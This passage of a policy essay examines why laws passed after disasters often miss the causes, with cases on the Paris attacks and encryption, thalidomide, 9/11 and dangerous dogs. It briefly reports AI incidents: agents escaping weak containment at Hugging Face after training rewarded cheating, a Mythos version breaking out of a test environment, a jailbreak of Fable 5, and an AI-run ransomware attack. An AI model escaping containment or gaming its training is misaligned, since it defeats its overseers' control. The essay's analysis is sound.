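Nobody had yet shown that encryption had played a part. GBH's *After Paris Attacks, Encrypted Communication Is Back In Spotlight* (2015) noted that the anonymous European officials who first made the claim had offered no evidence, and that a story about the attackers talking over PlayStation 4 consoles had already been debunked. On 17 November, GigaLaw's *Paris Terror Attacks Renew Debate Over Encryption in Apps* (2015) reported that American and French officials presumed the plotters had used encryption but had no definitive proof. The presumption was reasonable, since the Islamic State was known to use such tools, but McCain was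 already promising a law before it had been confirmed.

### How the attackers communicated

Police found a Samsung phone in a bin near the Bataclan, the concert hall where most of the victims died. At 21:42, as the attack there began, someone had used it to send a plain text message to a Belgian number: "we've left, we're starting". The phone also held a plan of the hall and the evening's programme. Its location records led police to a hotel where one of the plotters, Salah Abdeslam, had rented two rooms, according to *Rapport fait au nom de la commission d'enquête* (Fenech and Pietrasanta, 2016), the report of a French parliamentary inquiry. Security footage from the national stadium showed one of the bombers making a call, and investigators used his number to find four more phone lines.

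At the trial in 2021, a police investigator used phone records to reconstruct the chain of command. AfVT and Fenvac's *Compte rendu de la semaine du 13 au 17 septembre 2021* (2021), based on notes taken in court, reports that the teams at the stadium and the café terraces called contacts in Belgium, who then called the team at the Bataclan.

Police could read or trace much of this traffic once they had the phones. They did not know the numbers beforehand, because the attackers used each phone briefly and then threw it away. A law on encryption does not address that problem, since police cannot tap a phone without knowing its number.

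In December, however, four officials told the Washington Post that French investigators believed the suspects had used WhatsApp and Telegram to communicate with each other. The officials did not say when, how often or for what purpose, and it was unclear whether the apps had mattered to the plot's success (*Paris attack planners used encrypted apps, investigators believe*, 2015). Neither app guaranteed secrecy at the time. WhatsApp encrypted messages end to end only on some kinds of phone, Telegram did so only in its "secret chat" mode, and anyone with access to the servers could read group chats on both.

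Bernard Bajolet, the head of France's foreign intelligence service, gave the parliamentary inquiry the best evidence that encryption had done harm. His service had been following the network of Abdelhamid Abaaoud, the apparent organiser, since January 2015. Bajolet said that such terrorists used a phone only once and encrypted their communications, which his service could not always decode. If it was following the right network but could not read the messages, encryption may well have helped the plot go undetected. But Bajolet was describing how these terrorists generally worked, and he did not identify a message that would have exposed the plan.

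Some commentators went beyond the evidence in both directions. In March 2016, the emptywheel blog post *For Counterterrorism Experts, Absence of Evidence Equals Encryption* criticised the habit of treating missing messages as proof of encrypted ones. The objection is fair, because people who meet in person leave no messages either. But missing messages also cannot prove that encryption played no part, since secret chats are meant to leave little behind. The attackers most likely used encrypted apps for some of the preparation and relied mainly on disposable phones on the night.

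### What the services already knew

The parliamentary inquiry, led by the conservative Georges Fenech and the Socialist Sébastien Pietrasanta, heard from about 190 people. It found that all three Bataclan attackers were known to the French authorities.

One of them, Samy Amimour, had come under court supervision in 2012 over a plan to join a jihadist group abroad. He had to surrender his identity papers, stay in France and report to a police station every week. He apparently got new papers by claiming to have lost the old ones, and in September 2013 he left for Syria. When a judge asked to see Amimour and two other men under supervision, it emerged that none of them had reported for at least four weeks. Amimour had travelled with Ismaël Omar Mostefaï, who was already on a French security watchlist. Turkish officials told the inquiry that they had informed France of the pair's departure, but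 Mostefaï was not under surveillance before the attacks.

Abaaoud's escape is even harder to blame on encryption. In January 2015 Greek police were tracking a phone in Athens that linked him to a jihadist cell in the Belgian town of Verviers. The two countries had planned to act together, but the Belgians raided Verviers before the Greeks were ready. Abaaoud got rid of the phone and disappeared. In August a Frenchman returning from Syria told investigators that Abaaoud had asked him to pick an easy target, such as a concert. French services knew by then that Abaaoud was dangerous, but did not learn he was in France until after the attacks.

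On the morning after the attacks, French gendarmes stopped Abdeslam on his way to Belgium and let him go after half an hour. Belgium had entered his ordinary criminal record in Europe's shared police database but not its information that he had been radicalised. This mistake could not have caused the Paris attacks, but it left a member of the network free, and the same network bombed Brussels in March 2016.

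The emergency response also had a gap. Officers from a local police squad reached the Bataclan at 21:51 and one shot Amimour, but they told the inquiry they lacked the equipment to go further. Eight soldiers with assault rifles stood outside, but military rules barred them from joining in without orders and from lending the police their guns. The first specialist officers arrived 29 minutes after the local squad. France later gave local squads heavier weapons, shields and training for such attacks. This reform would probably have reduced the harm on 13 November if it had come in time.

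Even without these failures, the services might have struggled to stop the plot. The teams entered France only the day before the attacks, and their organisers had worked from Syria and Belgium. Alain Tourret, a member of the National Assembly, concluded from the inquiry's work that France could not have avoided the attacks (Assemblée nationale, *Question au Gouvernement n° 4130*). That may be too forgiving, since closer supervision of Amimour would at least have made it harder for him to reach Syria, though the Islamic State might then have sent somebody else. Still, the inquiry documented the failures by person and date, and nobody had documented encryption's role in such detail.

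Fenech and Pietrasanta wanted a single national counterterrorism agency with a shared database, like the American centre set up after September 11. France had three bodies for coordinating its services, and officials in Israel, Greece, Turkey and the United States could not tell the inquiry who their French counterpart was.

### The bill Britain had already published

Britain's draft Investigatory Powers Bill came out on 4 November 2015, nine days before the attacks, so it was not a response to them. It was meant to consolidate the state's surveillance powers and strengthen oversight of them. Theresa May, the home secretary, told the Commons that it would "not ban encryption", according to TechCentral.ie's *Encryption ban dropped from draft UK surveillance bill* (2015).

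The bill's wording was more open-ended than her assurance suggested. In a legal analysis, SCL, a British society for technology lawyers, pointed to a clause that let the government impose obligations on communications companies, including "the removal of electronic protection" that a company had itself applied. It was debatable whether this covered end-to-end encryption, because the company applies the protection but does not hold the key. The bill became law in 2016. Ministers had drafted and justified it before anyone knew of the Paris plot, so it would be unfair to call it a mismatched response to the attacks.

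### The Burr–Feinstein draft

Two events prompted the American proposal. Burr and Dianne Feinstein, the committee's senior Democrat, began promising a bill in December 2015, after the Paris attacks and a shooting in which a married couple killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI then went to court to make Apple help unlock an iPhone one of the killers had used. It dropped the case in March 2016, when it found another way to unlock the phone.

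The senators released a draft on 13 April. The U.S. Senate's *Compliance with Court Orders Act of 2016* (2016) would have required a company that received a court order to supply the data in an "intelligible format" or give the technical help needed to obtain it. Feinstein said the country needed strong encryption but also needed "to know when terrorists are plotting to kill Americans". A company that offers end-to-end encryption cannot read its users' messages, so it could have complied only by redesigning the service, even though the draft did not openly ban anything.

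The draft fails the prevention test as a response to San Bernardino. The FBI wanted to unlock the iPhone after the killers were dead, to look for accomplices and contacts. That is a legitimate purpose and might prevent a later attack, but unlocking the phone could not have saved the 14 victims. The draft passes the coverage test because Apple, which makes the iPhone, is an American company.

Whether the draft would have helped prevent the Paris attacks depends on the disputed evidence. The draft could have bound WhatsApp's American owner, but it would have had much less power over Telegram, a foreign service that one official thought the attackers had used more. Investigators would also have needed to know whose messages to request. If they had requested the right account's messages in time, access might have exposed the plot. Otherwise, the draft would have changed nothing about the disposable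 phones, the missing database entry or the failed arrest in Athens.

Comey had a better example in the May 2015 shooting in Garland, Texas. He told senators that one of the gunmen had exchanged 109 encrypted messages with a terrorist overseas that morning, and that the FBI still could not read them. Encryption had clearly hindered this investigation, though it is uncertain whether agents could have obtained and read the messages before the attack began.

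### What stopped it

The bill's opponents had organised before Paris. Human Rights Watch (2016) recalls a petition asking President Obama to reject any law weakening encryption. It passed 100,000 signatures on 27 October 2015, less than a month after it opened. Many of the technical experts had been involved in the issue for longer. In 1993 the National Security Agency developed the Clipper Chip, which would have given the government a way into encrypted calls. *Banning Encryption to Stop Terrorists* describes how Matt Blaze, a researcher at Bell Labs, publicly revealed serious flaws in the design, and the government never put the chip into general use.

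So when the draft appeared, its critics were ready to argue that any way in for the police would weaken security for everyone else, and that terrorists could switch to foreign apps. *How Terrorists Use Encryption*, a 2016 article from West Point's counterterrorism centre, accepts that terrorists exploit encryption but says no law can undo this, because the code is already widely available. (Defenders of open-weight AI models make the same point about published weights.) The article also notes that agencies can often hack the phone at either end or wait for the user to make a mistake.

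Sanchez, himself one of the critics, recalls in *Feinstein-Burr 2.0* (2016) that the bill met "near universal derision" from privacy advocates and security experts. The bill also lacked support inside the government. MacRumors' *Senate Draft Encryption Bill Called 'Absurd,' 'Dangerous,' and Technically Inept* (2016) relays a Reuters report that the White House declined to back it publicly because the administration was "deeply divided". AppleInsider's *Congress won't consider mandatory encryption bill after Apple battle*, citing a later Reuters report, adds that members of the Senate committee led by the bill's sponsors backed away and that nobody in the House offered support. Even the CIA and the NSA were ambivalent, because officials feared the law would interfere with their own use of encryption.

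The experts probably had their greatest effect before the attacks, when they persuaded other parts of the government. Also, no one could show that encryption had been decisive in Paris, so the evidence never met the condition in Litt's email. Burr and Feinstein circulated a revised draft later in 2016, but Congress did not pass that either.

Defeating the bill prevented a rule poorly suited to the problem, but it did nothing to fix the failures in Europe. Companies, campaigners and security researchers had strong reasons to fight over encryption, and no comparable group was pressing Belgium to complete its database entries. Congress could not have fixed those entries, but it had power over American technology companies, which may be part of why the debate in Washington focused on them.

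The police's underlying complaint remains. Calls for access to encrypted messages returned in 2017, when a man used WhatsApp shortly before carrying out an attack in London. In May 2026 the French parliament's intelligence committee reported that consumer encrypted apps now appeared in every field it monitored, from terrorism to espionage and arms proliferation (Sénat, 2026).

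## Why the rules missed the cause

The table compares the seven cases. Where a government took or considered several measures, the table shows the one that fitted the event worst.

| Event | Main causes | What the measure acted on | Older than the event? | Prevention and coverage tests | Causes still in place | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok's sexualised images | Weak safeguards; public posting on X; users' requests | Purpose-built nudification apps (the January version of the ban) | Yes | Fails both | All | Parliament passed wider wording in April 2026 |
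| Fable 5 jailbreak | A flaw in the safeguards | Users' nationality | The legal powers were | Mostly fails prevention as written; coverage doubtful | The flaw, until Anthropic repaired it | Commerce lifted the order after 18 days |
| Hugging Face break-in | Weak containment; missed warnings; training that rewarded cheating | Companies' ability to shut models down | Older than the public disclosure | Fails prevention; coverage doubtful because of the testing exemption | Containment and training | Still in a House committee in December 2026 |
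| Attacks involving closed models | Weak safeguards or containment at the developer | Open-weight models | Yes | Fails both | All | No general ban; officials had cited Kimi K3, not the attacks |
| September 11 | Weak cockpit doors; advice to cooperate; lax checkpoints; unshared watchlists | Checked baggage | Airlines already screened about 5% | Fails prevention; passes coverage | All, though other measures dealt with several | A second law in 2004 dealt with watchlists |
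| Thalidomide | No evidence on pregnancy; unsupervised trials | Proof that a drug works | Yes | Fails prevention; covers sales but not trials | All, though other provisions dealt with trials | The rule removed many ineffective drugs |
| Paris attacks | Known suspects lost from view; unshared records; disposable phones; perhaps encryption | Companies that cannot supply readable messages | The demand was | Prevention depends on disputed evidence; probably covers WhatsApp, perhaps not Telegram | Everything except encryption | Congress never voted on the draft |

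None of these measures began with a list of the event's causes. Most of them, or the powers and demands behind them, existed before the public heard of the event. Researchers have explained this kind of government response in several ways, and most of the cases fit more than one explanation.

### Acting before the facts are in

Senator John McCain promised a law on encryption while officials still only presumed that the Paris attackers had used it. Howard Lutnick issued the Fable 5 order the day after Amazon's chief executive raised the jailbreak with the treasury secretary. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act almost five weeks before OpenAI disclosed in its technical report that staff had looked into suspicious activity in June and let the test continue.

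Christopher Carrigan and Cary Coglianese, who study regulation, think this is typical. The Regulatory Review's *Assessing Regulations in the Wake of Disaster* summarises their argument that politicians often respond to a crisis with incomplete facts and fill the gaps with ideology. Some blame too little regulation, while others blame foolish government interference. Carrigan and Coglianese add that a disaster doesn't prove the existing rules were bad, because any rule short of a ban leaves some risk. A country that allows oil drilling will occasionally have a spill even if its regulators do everything right.

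Haste explains only some of the cases. By October 1962 Congress had known for months that thalidomide caused birth defects, and it passed the efficacy rule anyway. In 2004 Congress had the 9/11 Commission's findings and still banned cigarette lighters from aircraft cabins. Extra time lets lawmakers learn the cause, but they may still prefer a rule that addresses something else.

Time matters more after an AI incident, because the developer holds most of the evidence and decides when to publish it. After the Hugging Face break-in, Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, complained that Congress was "struggling to keep up" with the AI companies, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026). She meant that Congress should legislate faster, but if it does, it will more often have to rely on whatever the company has said in the first few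 days.

### Answers looking for a question

Kingdon's account of policy windows grew out of an older theory about organisations. *A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice* (Cohen, March and Olsen, 1972) describes "organised anarchies", whose members have inconsistent goals, do not really understand how the organisation works, and come and go. The theory drew mainly on studies of universities, but Cohen, March and Olsen thought that almost any organisation behaves like this some of the time.

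In an organised anarchy, problems, solutions, participants and occasions for a decision turn up more or less independently. Each occasion is like a garbage can into which people throw the problems and solutions they have, and the decision depends on what is in the can. A solution may exist before anyone has a use for it. Cohen, March and Olsen call a computer "an answer actively looking for a question", since a firm may own one before it discovers a payroll problem that it could help solve.

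They turned the idea into a computer simulation with ten decision-makers, ten choices and twenty problems. Making a choice takes as much effort as all the problems attached to it require, so a choice with no problems attached is the easiest to make. In each period, the decision-makers and the problems both move to the available choices closest to completion. Nobody ranks the problems by importance. In most versions of the simulation, decisions that solved problems were not the most common kind. The organisation often decided before any problem was attached to a choice, or after the problems had moved elsewhere.

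The thalidomide case partly fits the theory. Senator Estes Kefauver already had a solution, requiring proof that drugs work, and the birth defects gave Congress an occasion to decide something about drugs. The case fits less well in that Kefauver knew what he wanted. His hearings had been collecting evidence of useless drugs for more than two years. The legislature as a whole may behave as the garbage can theory describes even when its individual members have clear goals.

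The same thing happened in British medicine. Harold Shipman, a family doctor, murdered many of his patients before his exposure in 1998. Critics had complained for years that the General Medical Council, which decides who may practise as a doctor, was too protective of the profession. In *Regulatory crisis*, Hutter and Lloyd-Bostock (2017) found that people used the murders to advance this older reform agenda. The official inquiry exonerated the council but also criticised it at length. Hutter and Lloyd-Bostock conclude that a disaster's effects on regulation can be "very loosely connected" to the disaster itself. If the critics were right about the council, it needed reform regardless of the murders.

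A proposal written before an incident can also fit it well. In late June 2026, before the Hugging Face break-in, Moran introduced an AI Incident Reporting Act that would require developers to report safety incidents. Nextgov/FCW mentions it only as background to the Kill Switch Act. OpenAI's main failure that summer was that people who had seen warnings did not pass them on, and a reporting duty addresses that failure more directly than an off switch does. The Kill Switch Act also contains a reporting duty, though it is named for its off switch.

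### Accident, intention or neglect

Lawmakers also have to decide what kind of event they face. The political scientist Deborah Stone divided the stories people tell about causes into four kinds, summarised in the textbook chapter *Developing Causal Stories*. An accidental cause, such as a hurricane, is nobody's fault. An intentional cause is somebody knowingly doing harm, as when a company pollutes because it is more profitable. An inadvertent cause is a deliberate action, including a careless one, with results that nobody wanted. A mechanical cause is a machine, or a person following orders like one, carrying out what somebody else set in motion.

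These stories matter because each suggests a different party to regulate. If the harm was an accident, the government may only need to help the victims. If someone intended it, the response is to punish the wrongdoer, and if someone was neglectful, it is to impose duties on whoever should have been careful. If the cause was mechanical, the obvious party to regulate is the designer.

Any of the four stories could explain the Hugging Face break-in. The agents got out through software flaws that the maker did not know about, which sounds like an accident. OpenAI tested dangerous models with weak containment, which sounds like neglect. Training had rewarded the models for cheating, and they cheated, which makes the cause mechanical. Lieu chose a version of the intentional story when he said that a model had "gone rogue". If the model is the wrongdoer, a switch that stops it is a natural remedy.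 Klonick, the law professor who blamed OpenAI's carelessness, wanted audits and liability instead.

The choice of story also helps explain the first version of Britain's nudification ban. Ministers described a law against tools "designed to create" fake nudes, so they had in mind developers who intended the abuse. Nobody had shown that xAI designed Grok for this purpose. The stronger complaint was that the company had built weak safeguards and ignored warnings. The final Act fits that complaint better, because its "all reasonable steps" defence tests for neglect.

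*Regulatory Failures and Regulatory Solutions* (2009) found signs of this process in three Australian reforms, which followed an industrial explosion, terrorist attacks and a corporate collapse. The pressure for reform shaped the accepted explanation of what had gone wrong, and that explanation affected which risks the reforms reduced. How individual sites complied also mattered, so a rule based on the right explanation could still do little to reduce risk.

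*One event, three investigations*, a study of healthcare, goes further and starts from the position that investigators choose causes rather than find them, and that whoever has the official mandate usually makes this choice. This is partly right, since an investigator who singles out the short-circuit over the missing sprinkler in Mackie's house fire has made a choice. But the investigator can only choose from conditions that were really there. Even an investigator with an official mandate could not make a suitcase bomb a cause of the September 11 attacks, because no such bomb was involved.

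### Fixing what is within reach

Even officials who know the cause may have no power over it, so they use the powers they do have. Lutnick could restrict exports, but no statute clearly let him order Anthropic to repair or withdraw Fable 5. Ofcom could investigate X but not xAI. The US Congress had authority over WhatsApp's American owner but not over the Belgian officials who had left Salah Abdeslam's radicalisation out of a police database.

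The closest research on this concerns accident investigators, who have more training and usually more time than lawmakers. In principle, an investigator first identifies the causes of an accident and then recommends measures to fix them. To find out what leads investigators away from this ideal, Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel (2010), in *What you find is not always what you fix*, interviewed 22 investigators in Sweden who worked in road, rail and sea transport, healthcare, nuclear power and workplace safety.

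They found a wide range of influences. Most resembled the pressures that contribute to accidents in organisations, such as shortages of time and money, and had little to do with faulty reasoning. Many investigations stopped at "preventable causes", meaning those for which somebody could find a practical remedy at the time. A cause with no ready remedy might therefore never appear in the report.

According to Hutchinson's summary of *What you find is not always what you fix*, the investigators believed that they followed the ideal. But some stopped once they had traced the factors three steps back from the event, and some once they had about five fixes. Managers did not always welcome criticism, which made it harder to examine the managers' own part in an accident. Some investigators recommended changes that the organisation was already considering, much as legislators adopt a proposal that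 already exists. Others favoured changes inside their own organisation because those were easier to make. None of the investigators blamed a poor investigation method, which suggests that better manuals would not solve the problem.

In a follow-up report in Swedish, *Olycksutredning och sedan*, Lundberg, Rollenhagen and colleagues (2012) studied how investigators get their recommendations adopted when the recipient resists. They went back to the interviews, added three investigators from air traffic control and held discussion groups with 32 people. The report describes 18 strategies, one of which is to ask for less. For example, an investigator thought a speed limit of 30 km/h was justified through an entire town but expected drivers to reject it, and so proposed it for a shorter stretch of road. Another strategy, used when the party that ought to change will not, is to direct the recommendation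 at another party who can also improve the situation.

An example from the discussion groups shows how this can leave the main cause unaddressed. On some trains around Stockholm, late passengers jumped aboard through unlocked doors as the train was moving off, and several died. A European rule required the doors to stay unlocked if they had a handle and a step outside, and the staff needed both. The train operator could not change the rule, so it began closing the doors 30 seconds before departure, which helped but did not end the problem.

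Twenty-five interviews in one country cannot show how common each influence is, and the interviewees were advising organisations, not passing laws. Their recommendations were often sensible. An investigator who gets a short stretch of slow road has done more good than one who demands a long stretch and gets nothing. Lutnick could offer the same defence, at least for the first few days. But if professional investigators routinely drop causes they cannot fix, politicians probably do too.

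### What the public can see

A minister can show the public an app that the government is going to ban much more easily than the settings that decide which requests Grok refuses. Similarly, passengers can watch a machine scan their suitcases but can't watch an airline check a name against a complete watchlist. People can also easily understand a ban on foreigners without knowing what a classifier does.

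Supporters of the Kill Switch Act seem to have understood the value of a simple image. One told Nextgov/FCW that people needed "a foot ready at the brake". In the sponsors' announcement, published by Rep. Ted Lieu's office, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network said that "brakes are the reason cars go fast". It would be hard to find as good an image for a rule on what on-call staff must do when a monitor flags suspicious activity, but OpenAI's test could have ended at that step in June.

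Britain's Dangerous Dogs Act 1991, an older example, followed several widely reported attacks by pit bull terriers. Forster (2021), in *The Dangerous Dogs Act 1991*, recounts that the home secretary, Kenneth Baker, accepted in Parliament that many attacks were the fault of "irresponsible owners" and not of a particular breed. Baker singled out the pit bull anyway. Legislators can name a breed that people will recognise, but an owner's irresponsibility only becomes obvious after the dog has bitten somebody.

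The evidence that visibility is a separate cause of mismatches is weaker than the evidence for the other explanations. Baker may have thought that pit bulls were unusually dangerous. A visible measure can also be the right one, as the reinforced cockpit door shows.

### Dangerous dogs and the charge of reflex

Critics often describe laws like the Dangerous Dogs Act as reflexes: newspapers report an attack, and the government responds with a ban. *Pavlovian policy responses to media feeding frenzies* (Lodge and Hood, 2002) tests this idea by comparing policies on dangerous dogs in several Western European countries, then examining Britain and Germany closely. If the laws were reflexes, similar attacks should produce similar responses everywhere.

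The first half of the comparison partly supports the critics. Lodge and Hood found that a single dog bite can present a government with a "forced choice", in which it has to be seen to act, but only in certain political conditions. This is more likely when the attack happens in public, the victim is plainly innocent, other attacks preceded it, and no bigger story is competing for attention.

A crisis may briefly remove the usual obstacles to a new law, but Lodge and Hood found that a country's institutions still shape the response. In Germany, for example, the states regulated dangerous dogs separately, and the federal government then added a law of its own. Haupt, in *Who Let the Dangerous Dogs Out*, calls the states' action hasty. The Federal Constitutional Court upheld a ban on importing dangerous dogs but struck down a ban on breeding them and part of a new section of the criminal code.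 Britain's Parliament passed a single Act, which no British court could strike down.

Institutions also influenced how the British Act was enforced. Harding (2022), in *Responses to the issue of status dogs*, cites Lodge and Hood's finding that the police enforced it vigorously for a short time and then turned to other priorities. Despite the crisis, ministers refused to introduce the system of dog licences that the RSPCA, an animal welfare charity, had already been campaigning for with support from police and vets.

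So the reflex theory is better at explaining why and when governments acted than what they did. But two countries are a small sample, and despite their differences, both ended up restricting particular kinds of dog.

The British law may not have worked very well. The British Veterinary Association (BVA, 2023), which opposes breed bans, cites a review five years after the Act that found no significant fall in dog bites treated in a hospital emergency department. The Act targeted rare and savage attacks, so it could have prevented some of those without much effect on the total number of bites. Still, hospital admissions for dog bites in England have risen steadily since then, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the breed was the main problem.

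### How the cases differ

Only three of the seven measures in the table took effect in the form shown there: the Fable 5 order, baggage screening and the efficacy rule. Ministers dropped the narrow version of the nudification ban before Parliament voted on the wording. The Kill Switch Act is still a bill, Congress never voted on the encryption proposal, and no general ban on open-weight models has got beyond discussion. The explanations above therefore account better for what politicians propose than for what they enact. A sponsor can propose a bill while an incident is in the news, but enacting it takes a majority, and building one gives other people time to read the text.

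The cases also differ in how much we know about the cause. There is little doubt about how thalidomide reached American patients or how the September 11 hijackers got into the cockpits, so we can safely say that the efficacy rule and baggage screening did not address those events. In the Fable 5 case, everyone agrees that the safeguards had a flaw, but Anthropic and the government disagree about how dangerous it was. In the Hugging Face and Paris cases, the causes themselves are disputed, so any judgment about whether the kill switch or the Burr–Feinstein draft addressed them has to be more tentative.

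Finally, some of the measures missed the cause completely and others only in part. The January version of the nudification ban, baggage screening and the efficacy rule did nothing about any important cause, but each belonged to a larger package with other parts that did address the event. The Kill Switch Act is a partial mismatch, since its reporting duty might have helped. The Fable 5 order, as written, did not address the flaw, but it removed the danger by shutting the model down. The proposed curbs on Chinese open-weight models were not a mismatch with the break-in, because officials justified them on other grounds. No government in the seven cases responded only with measures that were complete mismatches.

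### Choosing cases by their appearance

All seven cases attract attention because a rule looks like a poor fit for the cause of the incident. They cannot show how often governments make this mistake, because they leave out the incidents where the rules did fit the cause.

Rules that address the cause of a disaster are not hard to find. When the Titanic sank in 1912, it had lifeboat places for only about half the people on board, and the radio operator of a nearby ship had gone to bed. Two years later, governments agreed on a convention that required lifeboat places for everyone and a continuous radio watch on many passenger ships. Similarly, after an untested medicine poisoned more than 100 people, an American law of 1938 required proof that drugs were safe.

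The 1938 law is also a reason not to rely too much on the explanations above. A bill to reform the old drug law had been before Congress since 1933, so this law too began as a waiting proposal. Congress passed it within a year of the deaths, and the poisonous medicine was a highly visible target. The reinforced cockpit door was also an older idea. If rules that address the cause have the same history as rules that don't, then haste, waiting proposals and visibility may be features of nearly all lawmaking after a disaster, and cannot by themselves explain why some rules miss the cause. Researchers would have to compare the two kinds of rules to find an explanation.

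They would also have to count the events that produced no new rule. Hutter and Lloyd-Bostock point out that many disasters lead to no reform, and a government that does nothing does not address the cause. The AI-assisted theft of Mexican government records led to less political action than the break-in at Hugging Face.

The data needed for a fairer count of AI cases is beginning to become available. *When AI Fails, What's Next* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) collects 9,705 entries from three public databases of AI incidents and uses language models to classify the reported responses in 6,893 of them. The categories include new restrictions, legal and regulatory action, and denial by the company responsible. The paper does not assess whether the responses worked or check that they happened. Researchers could, however, take a random sample of the incidents that led to a new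 rule and apply the prevention, coverage and remaining-risk tests to each. The sample would lean towards incidents that journalists find interesting. Because each entry rests on a single news article, the researchers would also have to establish what caused each incident before applying the tests.

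## What a mismatch costs, and how to reduce it

A mismatched rule can lead people to believe that the cause of an incident has been dealt with when it hasn't. It can also use up the chance to pass a better rule, be hard to remove, and do harm of its own. Most of the remedies take time, and if a government waits for the facts, interest in the issue may be gone by the time it has them.

### What the wrong rule leaves behind

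In July 1996 TWA Flight 800 exploded off Long Island, killing all 230 people on board. Many officials suspected a bomb. Within two months a commission under Vice President Al Gore proposed new defences against bombs, and in October President Clinton signed a law that included some of them. Four years after the crash, investigators concluded that vapour in a nearly empty fuel tank had exploded, probably because of a short circuit. In March 2001 a fuel tank exploded on a Thai Airways jet parked in Bangkok, killing a crew member. American regulators did not make airlines reduce the flammability of such tanks until 2008.

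The bomb law does not explain all of that delay. Investigators had asked for changes to fuel tanks as early as December 1996, and airlines objected to the expense. The harm from a mismatch is generally hard to measure, because the cause might have stayed in place even without the wrong rule.

It is even harder to measure how much a wrong rule reassures people. *Regulation and Sarbanes-Oxley* (Hart, 2009) suggests that regulation often results from the public's need for action in a crisis. If voters mainly want action, a rule that misses the cause may satisfy them as well as one that addresses it. Legislators can also reassure each other. The sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act said their bill dealt with the problems behind the Hugging Face break-in, and a colleague who believed them would see less need for rules on how companies run their tests.

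Once a rule is law, removing it can take a long time. Romano's *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation* calls this a one-way ratchet, and Romano's *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law* gives examples from American finance. Congress took decades to repeal its 1933 separation of commercial and investment banking, and eleven years to make small changes to a 1977 law on foreign bribery.

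An order that an official can withdraw is easier to undo. Commerce, for example, lifted the Fable 5 controls after eighteen days. But the TSA kept its shoe rule for nineteen years, even though it could have dropped it at any time. Repeal still depends on an official wanting it, and an official who drops a safety rule risks being blamed for the next attack.

Some rules also cause harm while they are in force. The Fable 5 order took a good tool away from people who were repairing software, and baggage screening probably led some travellers to drive instead of fly, which is more dangerous.

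### How long attention lasts

In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle". At first only experts know about a problem. Then an event alarms the public, and politicians promise a solution. People lose interest as they gradually learn what the solution would cost and that many of them benefit from the arrangements behind the problem. Another problem then takes its place. Downs gave no standard length for the cycle. He thought it applied mainly to problems that most people do not suffer from themselves, which describes most AI incidents so far.

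The espionage campaign that used Claude Code was front-page news in November 2025, but less than a month later Digital Spirits described the sense of urgency as "strangely absent". In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed, deep inside a 244-page document, that an early version of Mythos had broken out of a test environment and posted on public websites. Few people reacted. On 1 July a security firm reported what it believed was the first ransomware attack that an AI agent had carried out from start to finish, and even most AI policy specialists missed it.

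The Hugging Face break-in held attention for much longer. By 3 August, fifteen state attorneys general and the leaders of a House subcommittee had written to OpenAI. IAPP reports that AI stayed near the top of the congressional agenda through the autumn, and new bills were still appearing in November. Digital Spirits suggests that presentation made much of the difference, since the story was easy to tell and the companies said it mattered. If so, the length of a policy window depends partly on what a developer chooses to emphasise.

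Thomas Birkland's studies of disasters don't give a standard length for how long attention lasts either. His 1997 book compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. After each earthquake, a community of scientists and engineers pressed for safer buildings. Hurricanes had no comparable group at the time, and Congress mostly discussed relief for the victims. Attention therefore seems to last longer, or at least to achieve more, when an organised group keeps asking for change.

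### Whether a second chance comes

Birkland later followed aviation security through the Lockerbie bombing of 1988, TWA Flight 800 and September 11. Interest rose after each event and then fell, but ideas from earlier rounds came back in later ones. Downs had also noticed that a problem usually gets more attention after going through the cycle than it did before, and that agencies created during the alarm keep working after the public loses interest.

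One such agency is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 to inspect the firms that audit public companies. *Testimony of John C. Coates IV* (Coates, 2025) describes how later laws built on it. After Bernard Madoff's investment fraud came to light, Congress required stockbrokers to use auditors registered with the board. In 2020 Congress threatened to remove foreign companies from American stock exchanges if their governments kept the board's inspectors out, and in 2022 China let them in. Both laws were easier to write because the board already existed.

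The same thing happened outside finance. The 2004 intelligence reform came after an aviation law had passed, and British ministers widened their nudification ban within weeks. *The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* (2021) disputes that financial laws come mainly from crises, and finds that a wide range of events can lead to them. If that is right, legislators who miss one opportunity do not have to wait for the next crash.

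There are two reasons not to rely on this. First, it is easy to list the second laws that passed, but nobody keeps track of how often no second law followed. *The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* itself observes that the coalitions behind these laws rarely last, and sometimes break up during the debate. Second, the next chance to legislate often comes because more people have been hurt. Congress extended the audit rules to brokers only after Madoff's investors had lost billions of dollars.

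The content of the first law also affects how easily a mismatch can be corrected later. If the law creates an inspectorate with poor instructions, lawmakers can improve those instructions. But a law that only bans candles in nightclubs creates no inspectors or records, and it gives no agency a reason to ask about the doors.

### Independent investigation

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates civil aviation accidents and major accidents in other kinds of transport. It is separate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which writes the aviation rules, so it can say that a rule or the FAA itself was at fault. It can compel companies to hand over documents and testimony. The airline, the manufacturer and the unions help gather facts because they know the aircraft, but the board keeps their lawyers out and does the analysis itself. Courts may not use its finding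 on the cause as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, which gives companies less reason to withhold information.

The board usually publishes the basic facts within about a month and its finding on the probable cause after one or two years. It can recommend urgent changes at any time but cannot order them. Regulators and companies have adopted roughly four-fifths of its recommendations.

In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The FAA restricted helicopter flights in the area within days. Six weeks later the NTSB published its preliminary findings and urged the FAA to keep helicopters off one route while planes were using certain runways. The FAA closed the route that same week. The NTSB finished its investigation in January 2026.

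Congress has been much slower. In late July 2026, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy was still asking members to end a months-long standoff over competing measures (Shepardson, 2026, *NTSB chair urges Congress to pass aviation safety legislation*). The House and the Senate had different versions of the legislation (Ryan, 2026, *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill*). So a respected investigation can settle the cause and quickly change what a regulator does without leading to a new law.

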